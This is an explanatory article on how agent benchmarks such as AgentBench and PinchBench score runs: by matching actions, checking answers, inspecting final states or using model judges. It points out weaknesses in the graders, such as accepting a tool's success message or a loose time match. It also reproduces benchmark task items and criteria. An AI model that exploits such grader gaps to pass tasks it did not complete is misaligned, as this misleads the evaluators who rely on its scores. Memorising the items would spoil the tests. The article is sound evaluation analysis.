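# What agent benchmarks verify: AgentBench, PinchBench, and the difference between scoring decisions and checking outcomes

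## What an agent benchmark is and what its score can rest on

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that act through software tools. Each task gives the system an instruction and access to something it can change, such as a file system, a website or a calendar. The system works through several steps, and the benchmark scores the run. Developers use these scores to compare language models and help decide which to release. Two examples are AgentBench, an academic suite of eight environments from 2023, and PinchBench, a collection of office and coding tasks that the company Kilo AI published in 2026.

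What a benchmark score can show depends on what the benchmark checks before it awards a point. It may check the actions the system chose, what the system wrote when it finished, the files and records it left, or something that happened to a person elsewhere. Scores of 70% on two different benchmarks may therefore rest on very different evidence.

### The parts of a benchmark

A language model by itself only turns text into text, so it can write a request to open a file but cannot open it. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results and decides when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, defines an agent as a model plus its harness. A benchmark score therefore measures the two together. Ding, Dai and colleagues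 (2026), in *WildClawBench*, ran models under four harnesses and found that changing the harness alone could move one model's score by up to 18 points.

The tool calls take effect in a test environment, which may be a container (a sealed-off computer system that the benchmark can reset), a database, a copy of a website, or a mock service such as an imitation email provider. The transcript is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies it got. A grader then turns the run into a score. Most graders are scripts, but some are people or model judges, which are language models that work from a written scoring guide. One task can have several graders, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes benchmarks that require a pass from every grader and others that add up weighted scores.

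A little notation makes it easier to see what each kind of grader takes as its input. Write s₀ for the state of the test environment at the start: every file, record and setting in it. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which usually shows only part of the state, and chooses an action aₜ. A transition function T then produces the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). In Hugging Face's example the environment is a file system and the action is the command `touch foo.txt`. The new state contains one more file, and the next observation might be the updated file listing. After n actions the run has left a trajectory

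τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ, sₙ).

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu et al., 2026) counts a run as successful when the final state sₙ is in a set of acceptable final states. A set is needed because most tasks have more than one correct result. A meeting, for example, can have any sensible title.

Action matching compares the actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ with reference actions. Answer matching compares the agent's last message with a reference answer. A state check inspects sₙ, and a thorough one also compares it with s₀ to catch unwanted side effects, such as the deletion of an old appointment to make room. τ contains no information about the world outside the environment. The function T is code that the benchmark's developers wrote or installed, and if that code doesn't send email, no email is sent, whatever sₙ contains.

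### A meeting with Bob

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Schedule a meeting with Bob at 3 p.m. and tell him." This is a typical benchmark task. The *PinchBench* README lists scheduling meetings first among its tasks.

The agent looks up Bob's address and calls a calendar tool with the right date, a start time of 15:00 and Bob as a participant. The tool returns a message that it has created the event and notified the participants. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled and that Bob knows about it. The calendar in the test environment now holds a correct entry, but it is a mock service with no connection to a mail server, so Bob gets no notification.

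| Evidence | What the grader checks | Verdict on this run |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call | Did the agent call the calendar tool with Bob's address and 15:00? | Pass |
| The agent's claim | Does the last message confirm the meeting and the notice to Bob? | Pass |
| A record in the test environment | Is there an entry at 15:00 with Bob as a participant? | Pass |
| A real-world outcome | Did an invitation reach Bob? | Fail |

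The first three verdicts are false passes, because the grader accepted a run that did not do what the user wanted. The reverse error, a false fail, is just as easy to construct. An agent that writes an invitation file and emails it to Bob has done the job without the calendar tool, but a grader that requires the reference tool call would reject it. Anthropic reports a related case in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. The benchmark scored the run as a failure.

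An agent's claim to have done something is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight agent, which may announce a booking, but what matters is whether the database holds a reservation. Sometimes, though, what the agent says is part of the task. Microsoft, whose ThinkingBox benchmark runs agents in simulated business systems, describes a hotel task in which the agent may have to tell the guest that a room preference is not guaranteed. No database field records whether the agent said this, so a model judge reads the reply, while scripts check the booking and the support ticket.

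The third row of the table depends on how much of the state the grader checks. A grader that looks only at the calendar never tests the second half of the task, the message to Bob. A stricter grader would search the simulated outbox for that message and fail the run if it was missing, without any real email being sent. Part of the gap between record and reality can therefore be closed inside the test environment, provided that the simulated tools work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found a tool that does not, in a case very close to Bob's. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool results, has a tool for adding participants to a calendar event. The tool's description says that new participants will be emailed, but its code cannot send the email because it has no access to the simulated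 inbox. An agent that trusts the description therefore has no reason to write to anyone.

A check of the final state can also miss what happened on the way. If the agent books 2 p.m., emails Bob that time, and then corrects the calendar to 3 p.m. without telling him, the calendar ends up right but Bob turns up an hour early. A log would show the mistake. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of evidence. Its mock websites log each meaningful step, such as choosing a city or adding an item to a basket, and the grader matches the log against the events the task requires. The log is better evidence than the agent's own account because the website writes it, but it is still a record made inside the test environment.

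### The charge that benchmarks judge decisions and not outcomes

Several papers from 2026 introduce a new benchmark by making much the same criticism of older ones, that they judge what an agent decided or wrote and neglect what happened as a result. This criticism should be checked before it is repeated, because the researchers making it have a competing benchmark to justify. It can also mean two things that are easily confused, either that the grader checks no resulting state or that it checks only the state of a simulation.

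*Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) argues that many agent benchmarks "grade mainly the final response", which makes it hard to verify that the agent carried out the task. The paper distinguishes work that "sounds right" from an agent that "did the work", because a polished memo can come from an agent that consulted the wrong records or skipped a required update. Emelyanov and colleagues similarly object that comparing a run with a stored trajectory "scores the path instead of the outcome". *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) supports these concerns with tests on the 507 business workflows of ThinkingBox, where many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. Neither the tool calls nor the reply reliably showed whether the agent had finished the job.

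The first reading, though, is out of date as a description of the whole field. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) states that agent benchmarks "now run real calls and grade the state the agent leaves behind". Bellibatlu and colleagues list several that do, among them WebArena (simulated websites), OSWorld (a desktop computer) and AndroidWorld (a phone). Liang and colleagues, who are among the critics, rate nine earlier benchmarks on whether they check explicit environment states. Five get full marks, and two, AgentBench and PinchBench, get partial marks. GAIA, a set of questions with fixed answers, and ToolBench, a test of calling web services, get none. *OpenClawBench* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that benchmarks are "largely outcome- or action-centric" and overlook whether the agent used its evidence and tools soundly.

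The first reading holds for some benchmarks that appear to check more. In MedAgentBench, agents place orders in a simulated patient record. Bellibatlu and colleagues traced its code and found that write requests don't change any record. The tool still returns a success message to the agent, and the grader relies on that message.

Even when a benchmark checks the final state, its saved records may not be enough to confirm the score. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) examined stored runs from five benchmarks to see whether the saved files showed that the claimed result had occurred. They sorted the runs into pass, fail and unknown, then computed a lower bound by counting every unknown as a failure and an upper bound by counting every unknown as a success. For AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, both bounds matched the official score of 73.3%. For AndroidWorld,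 the official score was 61.0%, but half the runs were unknown and the bounds ran from 15.9% to 65.9%. The AndroidWorld sample had only 41 cases. Missing files prevent anyone from confirming the score afterwards, but they don't mean that the original grader was wrong when it ran. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats whether the agent succeeded and whether the claimed result occurred as separate layers of an audit.

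The second reading is more specific. Liang and colleagues complain that most evaluations "replace real application state with sandboxed artifacts", and they name PinchBench. In its calendar task the agent produces an .ics file, the standard format for calendar invitations, and its email tasks use an inbox made of text files. They conclude that PinchBench "mainly evaluates artifact generation" and can miss permission and tool-access problems that a real calendar program would cause. PinchBench's README describes the benchmark as a test of "practical outcomes". Ding and colleagues combine both readings in a broader criticism of "synthetic sandboxes", "mock-service APIs" and final-answer checks. None of these papers argues that AgentBench and PinchBench both grade only decisions.

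Liang and colleagues have some evidence that real applications matter. In their benchmark, agents operate working calendar, mail, notes and reminder programs, and 95.4% of the runs that did not pass involved a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to one of those programs. A test that asks only for a file would miss most of these errors. The figure does not include a comparison with the same agents doing the same tasks with plain files, so it does not show how much a file-based score overstates ability.

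Much of the dispute is about what "outcome" means. Anthropic defines it as the state of the environment at the end of a run, and gives a row in a database as an example. By that definition, WebArena and OSWorld measure outcomes, and the criticism that they don't is wrong. If an outcome is an effect on a real person, the criticism applies to nearly every benchmark, including the critics' own. The agents in *WildClawBench* use real shells, browsers and email clients, but they coordinate meetings with mocked participants. *Claw-Eval-Live* supplies controlled business services filled with prepared data, and *STAGE-Claw* runs real programs inside an isolated operating system. In these papers, "real" means real software, and the agents don't deal with real people.

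### Labels for the kinds of check

Comparison tables in recent papers reduce a benchmark's grading method to a word or two. Ding and colleagues use four labels. "Rule" means an exact match against a reference. "Exec" means the grader executes something, as when SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects, runs a project's tests on the agent's repair. "State" means inspecting the environment after the run, and "Hybrid" means combining several signals. They label AgentBench Rule and PinchBench Hybrid. The Hybrid label is consistent with *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, which describes PinchBench as combining automated checks with a model judge.

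The labels identify a checking technique but not how much of the real outcome it verifies. A check on a mock calendar and a check on a working one are both labelled "State", though neither confirms that an invitation was delivered. The labels also hide disagreement about how a benchmark is graded. Ding and colleagues write that rule-based grading, with AgentBench as an example, checks final answers, while Liang and colleagues credit AgentBench with partial state checking. Both descriptions are partly right, since AgentBench's eight environments do not all use the same grader.

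## How AgentBench scores its eight environments

A team led by researchers at Tsinghua University released AgentBench in August 2023. The original paper, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tested 27 language models. The conference version (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added two models and cut the web-browsing test set from 177 tasks to 100. The scores below come from the conference version unless another source is named. They are dated, since the best of the 29 models was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but they are still useful for seeing how the grading works.

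AgentBench's graders check different things in different environments. Liu and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of "reasoning and decision-making abilities", but that phrase describes the skills a model needs for the tasks rather than how they are graded.

| Environment | Example task | Metric | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Count the non-empty directories in /etc | Success rate | The submitted answer or the system's status |
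| Database | Mark students with more than 60 points as "PASS" | Success rate, averaged over three query types | The answer for SELECT, the table for INSERT and UPDATE |
| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that affected eastern North America | F1 | The set of entities the agent submits |
| Card game | Beat a scripted opponent | 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate | The result of the match |
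| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Game progress | The agent's guesses, as judged by GPT-3.5 |
| Household | Put a pan on the dining table | Success rate | The state of the simulated house |
| Web shopping | Buy a redwood-coloured queen-size bedspread set for under $70 | Average reward | The product bought |
| Web browsing | Find a forum post and upvote it | Step success rate | Each chosen action, against a recorded one |

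### The terminal, the database and the knowledge graph

An operating-system task gives the agent a terminal in a fresh Ubuntu container and at most eight rounds. Some tasks are questions, such as how many files a directory holds. Others are operations, such as making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. One rule covers both. Each task comes with a chain of check scripts, f₁ to fₙ. If x₀ is the agent's answer, script k receives that answer and the outputs of all the earlier scripts:

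xₖ = fₖ(x₀, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

The run passes only if every script ends with exit code 0, the number a program returns when it finishes without an error. For a counting question, the first script might count the files and the second compare that count with the agent's answer. For an operation, the agent announces that it has finished instead of submitting an answer, and the scripts then check the system's state.

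How much a script catches depends on the person who wrote it. Liu and colleagues had eight annotators with a programming background turn Stack Overflow problems into tasks, which took about two hours per problem. This produced about half of the instructions, and GPT-4 wrote most of the rest. The team kept a generated question only if its reference solution passed the checks. The pass rule doesn't require a check for unwanted side effects, so a script that tests only file permissions would still pass an agent that set them correctly but also deleted a log.

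The database environment separates answers from changes more cleanly. The agent sends SQL commands to a MySQL database in a container. For SELECT tasks, which only ask for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, ignoring the order of the items and treating 5, "5.0" and "+5" as the same number. For INSERT and UPDATE tasks, the grader ignores the agent's answer and checks the table. It computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the table's contents change, and compares it with the hash of the table after the correct SQL command. A single extra row fails the run, so the check catches unwanted side effects inside that table. Later benchmarks use the same method.

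The success rate is the plain average of the rates for the three query types, so the table checks carry two-thirds of the weight however many tasks of each type there are. This helped GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4, by 36.7 to 32.0. GPT-4 solved 32% of each type. GPT-3.5 solved only 21% of the SELECT tasks and 23% of the INSERT tasks, but 66% of the UPDATE tasks:

(21 + 23 + 66) / 3 = 36.7.

GPT-3.5 generated the INSERT and UPDATE tasks, which could have given it an advantage on them. To check for this bias, Liu and colleagues had Claude 2 re-annotate a small batch. GPT-3.5 still outscored GPT-4 on updates, 92% to 66%, which is evidence against the bias. But GPT-4's success rate on updates was twice what it had been on the original tasks, so the absolute numbers deserve little trust, even though the ranking held.

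On average across all models, 53.3% of database runs failed before reaching either check because the agent responded in the wrong format. The instructions include a warning that this means an immediate fail. Low database scores in 2023 therefore largely reflected trouble with the format.

In the knowledge-graph environment the agent answers questions from Freebase, a store of more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. It has seven query tools and at most 15 actions. It changes nothing in the graph, so the answer is the only result there is to check. The answer isn't free text either. The agent names one of the sets of entities that its queries have produced, and the grader compares that set with the reference set:

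F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the submitted entities that are correct and R is the share of the correct entities that the agent submitted. Suppose the right answer is two musicians and the agent submits those two plus a third. Then P is 2/3, R is 1, and the run earns 0.8. The dataset also stores a reference sequence of tool calls for every question, which would have made action matching possible, but F1 ignores it.

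An agent can fail here even when it knows the answer. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from much the same team, describes a run in which GLM-4-9B inferred the right answer, then repeated it in the wrong format instead of confirming it with the tools, and the run failed. That verdict is a false fail if the purpose is to get questions answered, but it is reasonable if the purpose is to test whether a model can use a database.

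### Two games and a simulated household

The card game, Aquawar, comes from a 2021 agent competition at Tsinghua. Each side commands four fish with 400 health points each, and the side with more fish alive at the end wins. The agent plays against a simple scripted opponent. Its score is

reward = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate,

where the damage rate is the damage inflicted relative to total health. An agent that loses every match but takes away half of the other side's health scores 0.15. In the body of their paper Liu and colleagues call the metric a win rate, but their appendix gives this formula, so GPT-4's 74.5 does not mean that it won 74.5% of its matches. If the damage rate cannot go above 1, GPT-4 must have won about 64% or more.

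The grader does not score the quality of individual moves, so a strange move that leads to a win counts as much as a conventional one. However, an agent that fails to produce a legal move in five attempts forfeits the match.

A lateral thinking puzzle starts with an odd story, and the agent has to find the explanation by asking questions that the host can answer with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". GPT-3.5 is the host. It also condenses the true explanation into key points, turns the agent's questions and their answers into statements, merges these into one sentence, and checks whether that sentence contains a given key point. The score is the share of key points reached. One puzzle, in which people count the stairs of an abandoned building at night and find no stairs there the next day, has five key points, so an agent that works out two of them scores 0.4.

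This makes GPT-3.5 a model judge. As host, it can send the agent in the wrong direction with a wrong answer, and it can then misjudge how far the agent got. Liu and colleagues compared the system with human evaluation. On two secondary metrics, it was sometimes more lenient than people, especially towards open-source models. They write that it can match human evaluation on game progress, the main metric, but they give no agreement rate with that claim. GPT-3.5 was also one of the models under test, so it was both host and player in some of these games.

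The household tasks come from ALFWorld, an existing text simulation of rooms and objects. The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads what happens. After every action, the simulator tests whether the goal has been met, for example whether the pan is on the table. An agent gets no credit for wrongly claiming to have finished. The simulator checks only the goal, so an agent that leaves every cupboard open along the way still passes if it meets the goal.

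When the agent's output breaks the required format, the harness also replaces it with the permitted command whose wording is most similar. A passing run may therefore include commands that differ from what the agent wrote. GPT-4 passed 39 of the 50 tasks, and Liu and colleagues took this 78% as a sign of "practical usability in this scenario". That is fair if the scenario is the text game, but the result is weak evidence about performance in a real kitchen, where an agent would have to handle physical objects.

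### The shopping reward

For web shopping, AgentBench uses an existing simulated shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built it from about 1.18 million products listed on amazon.com. The agent receives an instruction, searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size or colour, and clicks "Buy Now", which ends the run without any payment or delivery. The grader then compares the purchased product with what the instruction asked for:

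reward = type factor × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1).

"Price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 if it costs more. One of the instructions in the WebShop paper asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rain, has puffy soles and costs less than $90. The grader stores this as two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", one colour option and one price limit. Suppose the agent buys a waterproof black-and-blue sneaker with hard soles for $80. It has matched one attribute and the option, and it has kept to the price. With a type factor of 1, the reward is

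(1 + 1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

The type factor prevents credit for the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may share a pack size and attributes such as "cruelty-free". The grader compares the nouns in the titles of the purchased and target products and sets the factor to 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0 depending on the overlap. With a factor of 0.5, the sneaker purchase would earn 0.375.

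The agent earns the full reward for any product that meets all the requirements, even if it isn't the one from which the instruction was written. The grader can therefore accept solutions that its designers did not anticipate. The score depends on labels, however, so a shoe that keeps the rain out loses credit if it lacks the right label. Yao and colleagues made the labels by extracting typical phrases from product titles and descriptions, removing the bad ones by hand and attaching the remaining 670 attributes to products.

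Partial credit also makes the average reward higher than the share of purchases that meet every requirement. Yao and colleagues tested a rule that uses no AI model. It pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. The rule scored 45.6 out of 100 but met every requirement only 9.6% of the time. Expert human shoppers scored 82.1 and met every requirement 59.6% of the time. AgentBench reports the average reward, so GPT-4's score of 61.1 does not mean that it bought the right thing 61% of the time. Claude 3 Opus scored 27.9, which is lower than the rule's score, although the two may have been tested on different instructions.

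There is some evidence that skill in this simulation carries over to real shops. Yao and colleagues trained agents in WebShop, then ran them on amazon.com and ebay.com and found similar performance. AgentBench does not include such a test.

### Web browsing as a comparison with recorded steps

Web browsing is the only one of the eight environments graded by action matching. Its tasks come from Mind2Web, whose annotators carried them out on real websites and recorded each step. The agent sees a saved copy of one page and chooses an element and an operation (click, type or select an option). *Mind2Web* (2023) counts a step as successful only if both the element and the operation are correct, including any text to enter or option to select. A task succeeds only if all its steps do.

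The grader judges each step independently and supplies the recorded history of earlier actions. If the agent chose the wrong city in step two, it still starts step three from a page on which the annotator chose the right one. Because the agent never has to notice or repair its own mistakes, step success is a much easier standard than finishing a task. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would complete about 35% of ten-step tasks if its errors were independent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Liu and colleagues made step success their main metric because even the best models completed under 10% of whole tasks.

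AgentBench also makes each step easier. A small language model first ranks the elements on the page, and the agent then chooses from the top ten by answering multiple-choice questions with five candidates at a time. GPT-4 got 29.0% of the steps right under these conditions.

The criticism that benchmarks score decisions rather than outcomes is accurate for Mind2Web, where the agent's choices have no effect, even in a simulation. The agent may be told to upvote a forum post, for example, but the page is a snapshot with no vote count to change. The grader can only check whether the agent would have clicked where the annotator clicked. A step can have more than one acceptable element, but an agent that takes a different and equally good route through the site still fails, which is the usual objection to action matching.

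### How eight results become one score

The eight metrics don't share a scale. The average model scored 30.7 on shopping and only 3.5 on the puzzles, so shopping would dominate a plain average. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each result by the average score of the 27 models from the first round, and then take the mean of the eight ratios. They fixed these averages so that later models would get comparable scores. GPT-4's overall score can be rebuilt from its results:

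| Environment | GPT-4's score | Average of 27 models | Ratio | Share of GPT-4's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 | 12.2% |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 | 7.7% |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 | 13.2% |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 | 19.4% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 | 14.8% |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 | 18.7% |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 | 6.2% |
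| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 | 7.8% |

The ratios add up to 32.06, and dividing by 8 gives GPT-4's published score of 4.01. The score is a multiple of the 2023 average, not a percentage. The average model that year scored 1, so GPT-4 did about four times as well.

Action matching supplied 7.8% of this total, so GPT-4's AgentBench score is not mainly a measure of whether the model chose the expected actions. The share varies between models. Dolly-12b, an open model that scored close to zero almost everywhere else, got about two-thirds of its total score of 0.14 from web browsing, perhaps because a model can sometimes pick the right option in a multiple-choice question by luck. Claude 2 scored zero on web browsing.

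The weighting solved the problem with shopping, but it gives the puzzles too much influence. The average puzzle score was so low that one extra point there raises the overall score almost nine times as much as one extra point in shopping. A model that scored 100 in every environment would have an overall score of about 10.1, and more than a third of that would come from the puzzles, where GPT-3.5 is both host and judge. The weights also don't depend on the number of tasks in each environment. The card game, which has a test set of 20 matches, supplied nearly a fifth of GPT-4's total, while the 300 database tasks supplied less than 8%.

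### Why "Rule" is the wrong label

Ding and colleagues label AgentBench "Rule" and claim that it checks final answers. This description fits the SELECT tasks in the database environment. It fits the knowledge graph less well, since F1 gives partial credit, and it fits only the question half of the operating-system environment. In the other five environments, the score does not depend on a final answer. Web browsing uses matching, but the grader matches individual steps. In the puzzles, a language model, not a fixed rule, makes the decision.

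Knowledge-graph answers and SELECT answers supplied about 16% of GPT-4's overall score. The state of the environment supplied about 49%, counting the edited tables, the household, the purchases and the results of the card game. These figures leave out the operating-system tasks, because the published success rate doesn't separate questions from operations. If all the tasks GPT-4 passed there were questions, the share from final answers would rise to about 28%, and if they were all operations, the share from the environment's state would rise to about 62%. The rest of the score came from the model judge and recorded web actions.

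"Hybrid" would describe AgentBench better, and the partial mark for state checking from Liang and colleagues is also closer to the truth.

### The function-calling version

Zhang and colleagues describe a later revision called AgentBench-FC, for "function calling", in which the agent sends structured tool calls instead of text in a prescribed layout. It keeps the operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and shop environments, and drops the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. The three dropped environments made up 42% of GPT-4's original score. Dropping them also removed the only model judge and the only action matching, so every remaining grader checks an answer or a state.

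AgentBench's new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Zhang and colleagues report the rate of full success in each environment and take a plain average of those rates, the method that the original paper had rejected. In shopping, GPT-4's score of 61.1 in the original AgentBench is an average reward with partial credit, while GPT-5's 33.7 in the new version is a success rate. Some rows in the newer results mix the two measures because they include shopping rewards copied from earlier papers.

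In the new version, GPT-5 averaged 52.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning averaged 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on tasks from the same five environments, which raised its average from 37.2% to 70.4%. Even a model with 3 billion parameters reached 60.0% after such training.

These gains were mostly specific to the environments. On BFCL-v3, a separate test of function calling, the 32B model improved only from 59.9 to 61.4. In another experiment, a 14B model trained only on the shopping environment scored 60.3% there but 0% on the household environment, where the untrained model scored 8.7%. A high score on AgentBench-FC can therefore come from training in its particular environments, even though its graders check results and not just choices.

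People were still running commercial models on the new version in late 2025. Steel.dev's third-party copy of the AgentBench leaderboard lists a community submission for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58.9%, just below the trained 3-billion-parameter model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the entry doesn't show that anyone uses AgentBench to compare the leading models of late 2026.

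## How PinchBench grades files, transcripts and written work

PinchBench compares language models by running them in one agent, OpenClaw, which Ding and colleagues describe as an open-source personal AI assistant. OpenClaw is a harness, and the user chooses the model that runs in it. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, tested models in OpenClaw and four other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

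PinchBench comes from Kilo Code, a company that some papers call Kilo AI. Kilo's *PinchBench v2* says the benchmark started as a side project of Brendan O'Leary, who works in developer relations at the company. The benchmark's About page, *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, says it is meant to help users choose among the more than 500 models that Kilo offers. Kilo gains if OpenClaw becomes more popular, because it sells a hosted version called KiloClaw, but it has less obvious reason to favour any one model, because it offers many competing ones.

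Every model gets the same tasks in the same harness, OpenClaw, and the leaderboard compares success rate, speed and cost. The ranking is useful to someone who has already chosen OpenClaw but less informative for everyone else, because changing the harness alone can change a model's score by many points.

### What a task file contains

Each PinchBench task is a text file in a public repository. *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*, a set of Chinese-language notes from May 2026, reproduces the template. The file opens with settings: the task's name, category, grading type, time limit (120 seconds in the template) and a list of files for the workspace, the folder in which the agent works. In one task, the agent has to find a deadline in project notes, so the list has to include those notes.

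Five parts follow the settings:

- The prompt is the message that the agent receives.
- The expected behaviour describes acceptable ways of solving the task, as background for the model judge.
- The grading criteria are a checklist of small requirements, such as the right date or the right attendee.
- The automated checks are a Python function, `grade(transcript, workspace_path)`, that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each criterion.
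- The scoring guide gives the model judge a weight for each criterion and a description of what earns each score.

The Python function's two inputs largely determine what it can check. With the workspace path, it can open any file left in the folder after the run, which is one part of the final state sₙ. It can detect damage to a supplied file only if the task's author wrote a comparison with the original. With the transcript, it can read the agent's messages and tool calls. OpenJarvis, a separate agent project, has its own version of the grader, and the documentation of its *PinchBench* module shows the transcript format. Each tool call becomes a message with the tool's name and parameters, and a second message contains the text the tool returned.

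A task can also run over several sessions. The `new_session` setting clears the conversation but keeps the workspace, so the agent starts again with only the files it left behind. One of the original tasks uses several sessions to test whether the agent can store information and recall it later. This is a stricter test than looking for a memory file, because the agent has to find and use what it stored.

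### The three grading types

Kilo Code uses three types of grading in PinchBench. In an automated task, a Python function does all the grading. It checks, for example, whether a file exists, whether its content matches a pattern or whether the agent used a certain tool. In a judged task, a language model rates qualities such as completeness and appropriateness. A hybrid task combines the two methods, and most tasks are hybrid, according to the Chinese-language notes.

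The judge gives each criterion 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the weights turn these ratings into one number. Suppose an email has three criteria with weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, and the judge rates them 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The judge's score is

J = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.

A hybrid score is a weighted mix of this number and the automated score A:

H = wA + (1 − w)J,

where w is the weight of the automated part. With equal weights, a market report that the judge rates as perfect but that fails half of the automated checks gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Good prose can therefore make up for a missing fact or file. Koc describes a stricter rule in ShellBench, where a task graded with a scoring guide counts as complete only if every required criterion passes.

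The formula works only if both parts use the same scale, and at first they didn't always. PinchBench's *Releases*, the project's change log, records a fix in version 1.2.0 that converts the judge's totals to a scale from 0 to 1. Without that conversion, a judge's score of 4 out of 5 would enter the formula as 4 instead of 0.8.

The early versions also ran the judge through OpenClaw, along with the personality files that shape the assistant's manner. These files could prevent the judge from replying in the structured format the grading software needed. Version 1.2.0 added an option to call the judge model directly, and version 2.0 made that the default.

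### The calendar task, criterion by criterion

In the calendar task, the agent turns a request in ordinary language into a valid .ics file with the right date, time, attendees and description. smolBSD's *PinchBench Tasks Summary* (2026), an agent's own log of its work on the tasks, gives an example from March 2026. The agent created an event called "Project Sync" on March 24 at 3 p.m., with john@example.com as the attendee. An .ics file is plain text, and the central lines for this event would look something like this:

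```
DTSTART:20260324T150000
SUMMARY:Project Sync
ATTENDEE:mailto:john@example.com
```

The Chinese-language notes describe the same task with different details. The attendee is bob@example.com, the title is "Q3 Review", and the description must mention "product launch" and "revenue". The two accounts may refer to different versions of the task, but the kinds of requirements are the same, and a script can check all of them in the file.

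| Criterion | What satisfies it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid file | An .ics file in the workspace | The event is in nobody's calendar |
| Date | 20260324 in the start line | The event could clash with another appointment |
| Time | T150000 in the start line | The time zone |
| Attendee | The right email address | The attendee has received nothing |
| Title | The requested words | Little |
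| Description | The required keywords | The text around the keywords |

The time is the hardest of these to check. If the start line ends in T150000Z, the Z stands for Coordinated Universal Time, so the meeting is at 11 a.m. in New York. A script that only searches for "T150000" would accept the line with or without the Z. PinchBench's actual script had a more basic fault. Until version 1.2.0, in April 2026, it could accept an event at 3 a.m., so an agent that confused morning and afternoon might have wrongly passed that criterion.

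An error of this kind would lower the agent's score only a little, even if the script caught it. The notes list five criteria: date, time, attendee, title and description. If all five count equally, an event at the wrong hour still scores 0.8, although anyone relying on it would show up at the wrong time.

According to the notes, the grader accepts either an .ics file in the workspace or a call to a calendar tool in the transcript. This avoids wrongly failing an agent that uses a working calendar instead of writing a file. But two runs can then earn the same points, one for a file the agent left behind and the other for a tool call that proves only that the agent asked for an event.

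Even when the file meets every criterion, no meeting has been scheduled, and John, like Bob in the earlier example, hasn't been told about one. This is a failing only if the user asked for a meeting rather than a calendar file, because they would still have to arrange it themselves.

### Email drafts and outside services

Under the heading of practical outcomes, the *PinchBench* README includes the question "Did it actually create the file, send the email, or schedule the meeting?" Of these three outcomes, the graders for the original 23 tasks could check only the first. None of the three email tasks requires the agent to send anything. One is to draft an email declining a meeting, which smolBSD's agent saved as `email_draft.txt`. The other two are to write a report that sorts messages by urgency and to summarize what an email archive contains on a topic. Kilo Code's descriptions of the individual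 tasks are accurate about this, so the overstatement is only in the README's question.

Several tasks do involve the outside world, but only for information. The agent looks up a share price, compiles a list of technology conferences or researches a market, then writes up what it found. These tasks are harder to grade because the right answer can change from day to day. For example, smolBSD's agent reported Apple shares at $255.71. A script with a fixed reference price would soon reject correct answers, and a script that only looks for a dollar amount would accept an invented one. A better check would compare the reported price with the search results in the transcript.

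The conference task shows the same difficulty. smolBSD's log lists the task as finding five upcoming conferences and marks it as completed on March 13, 2026. One of the five is CES 2026, which took place in January. A list like this can fail the request even if every entry is a real event with a correct date and a working link. A script would detect the error only if it compared every date with the date of the run.

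Version 2.0 added tasks that come closer to using outside services. Kilo mentions cleaning up a list in Todoist, a to-do app, and the Chinese-language notes mention Google Workspace tasks and sorting GitHub issues. The template gives graders the same two inputs for these tasks as for all the others, the transcript and the workspace path. A grader can therefore check the service's records only if the service keeps them in the workspace or the task's author wrote code to query the service. Otherwise, the evidence that an item was removed from the to-do list is the tool's reply in the transcript. That evidence can be weak. MedAgentBench's tool, for example, reports success without changing any record.

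### The faults that version 2.0 addressed

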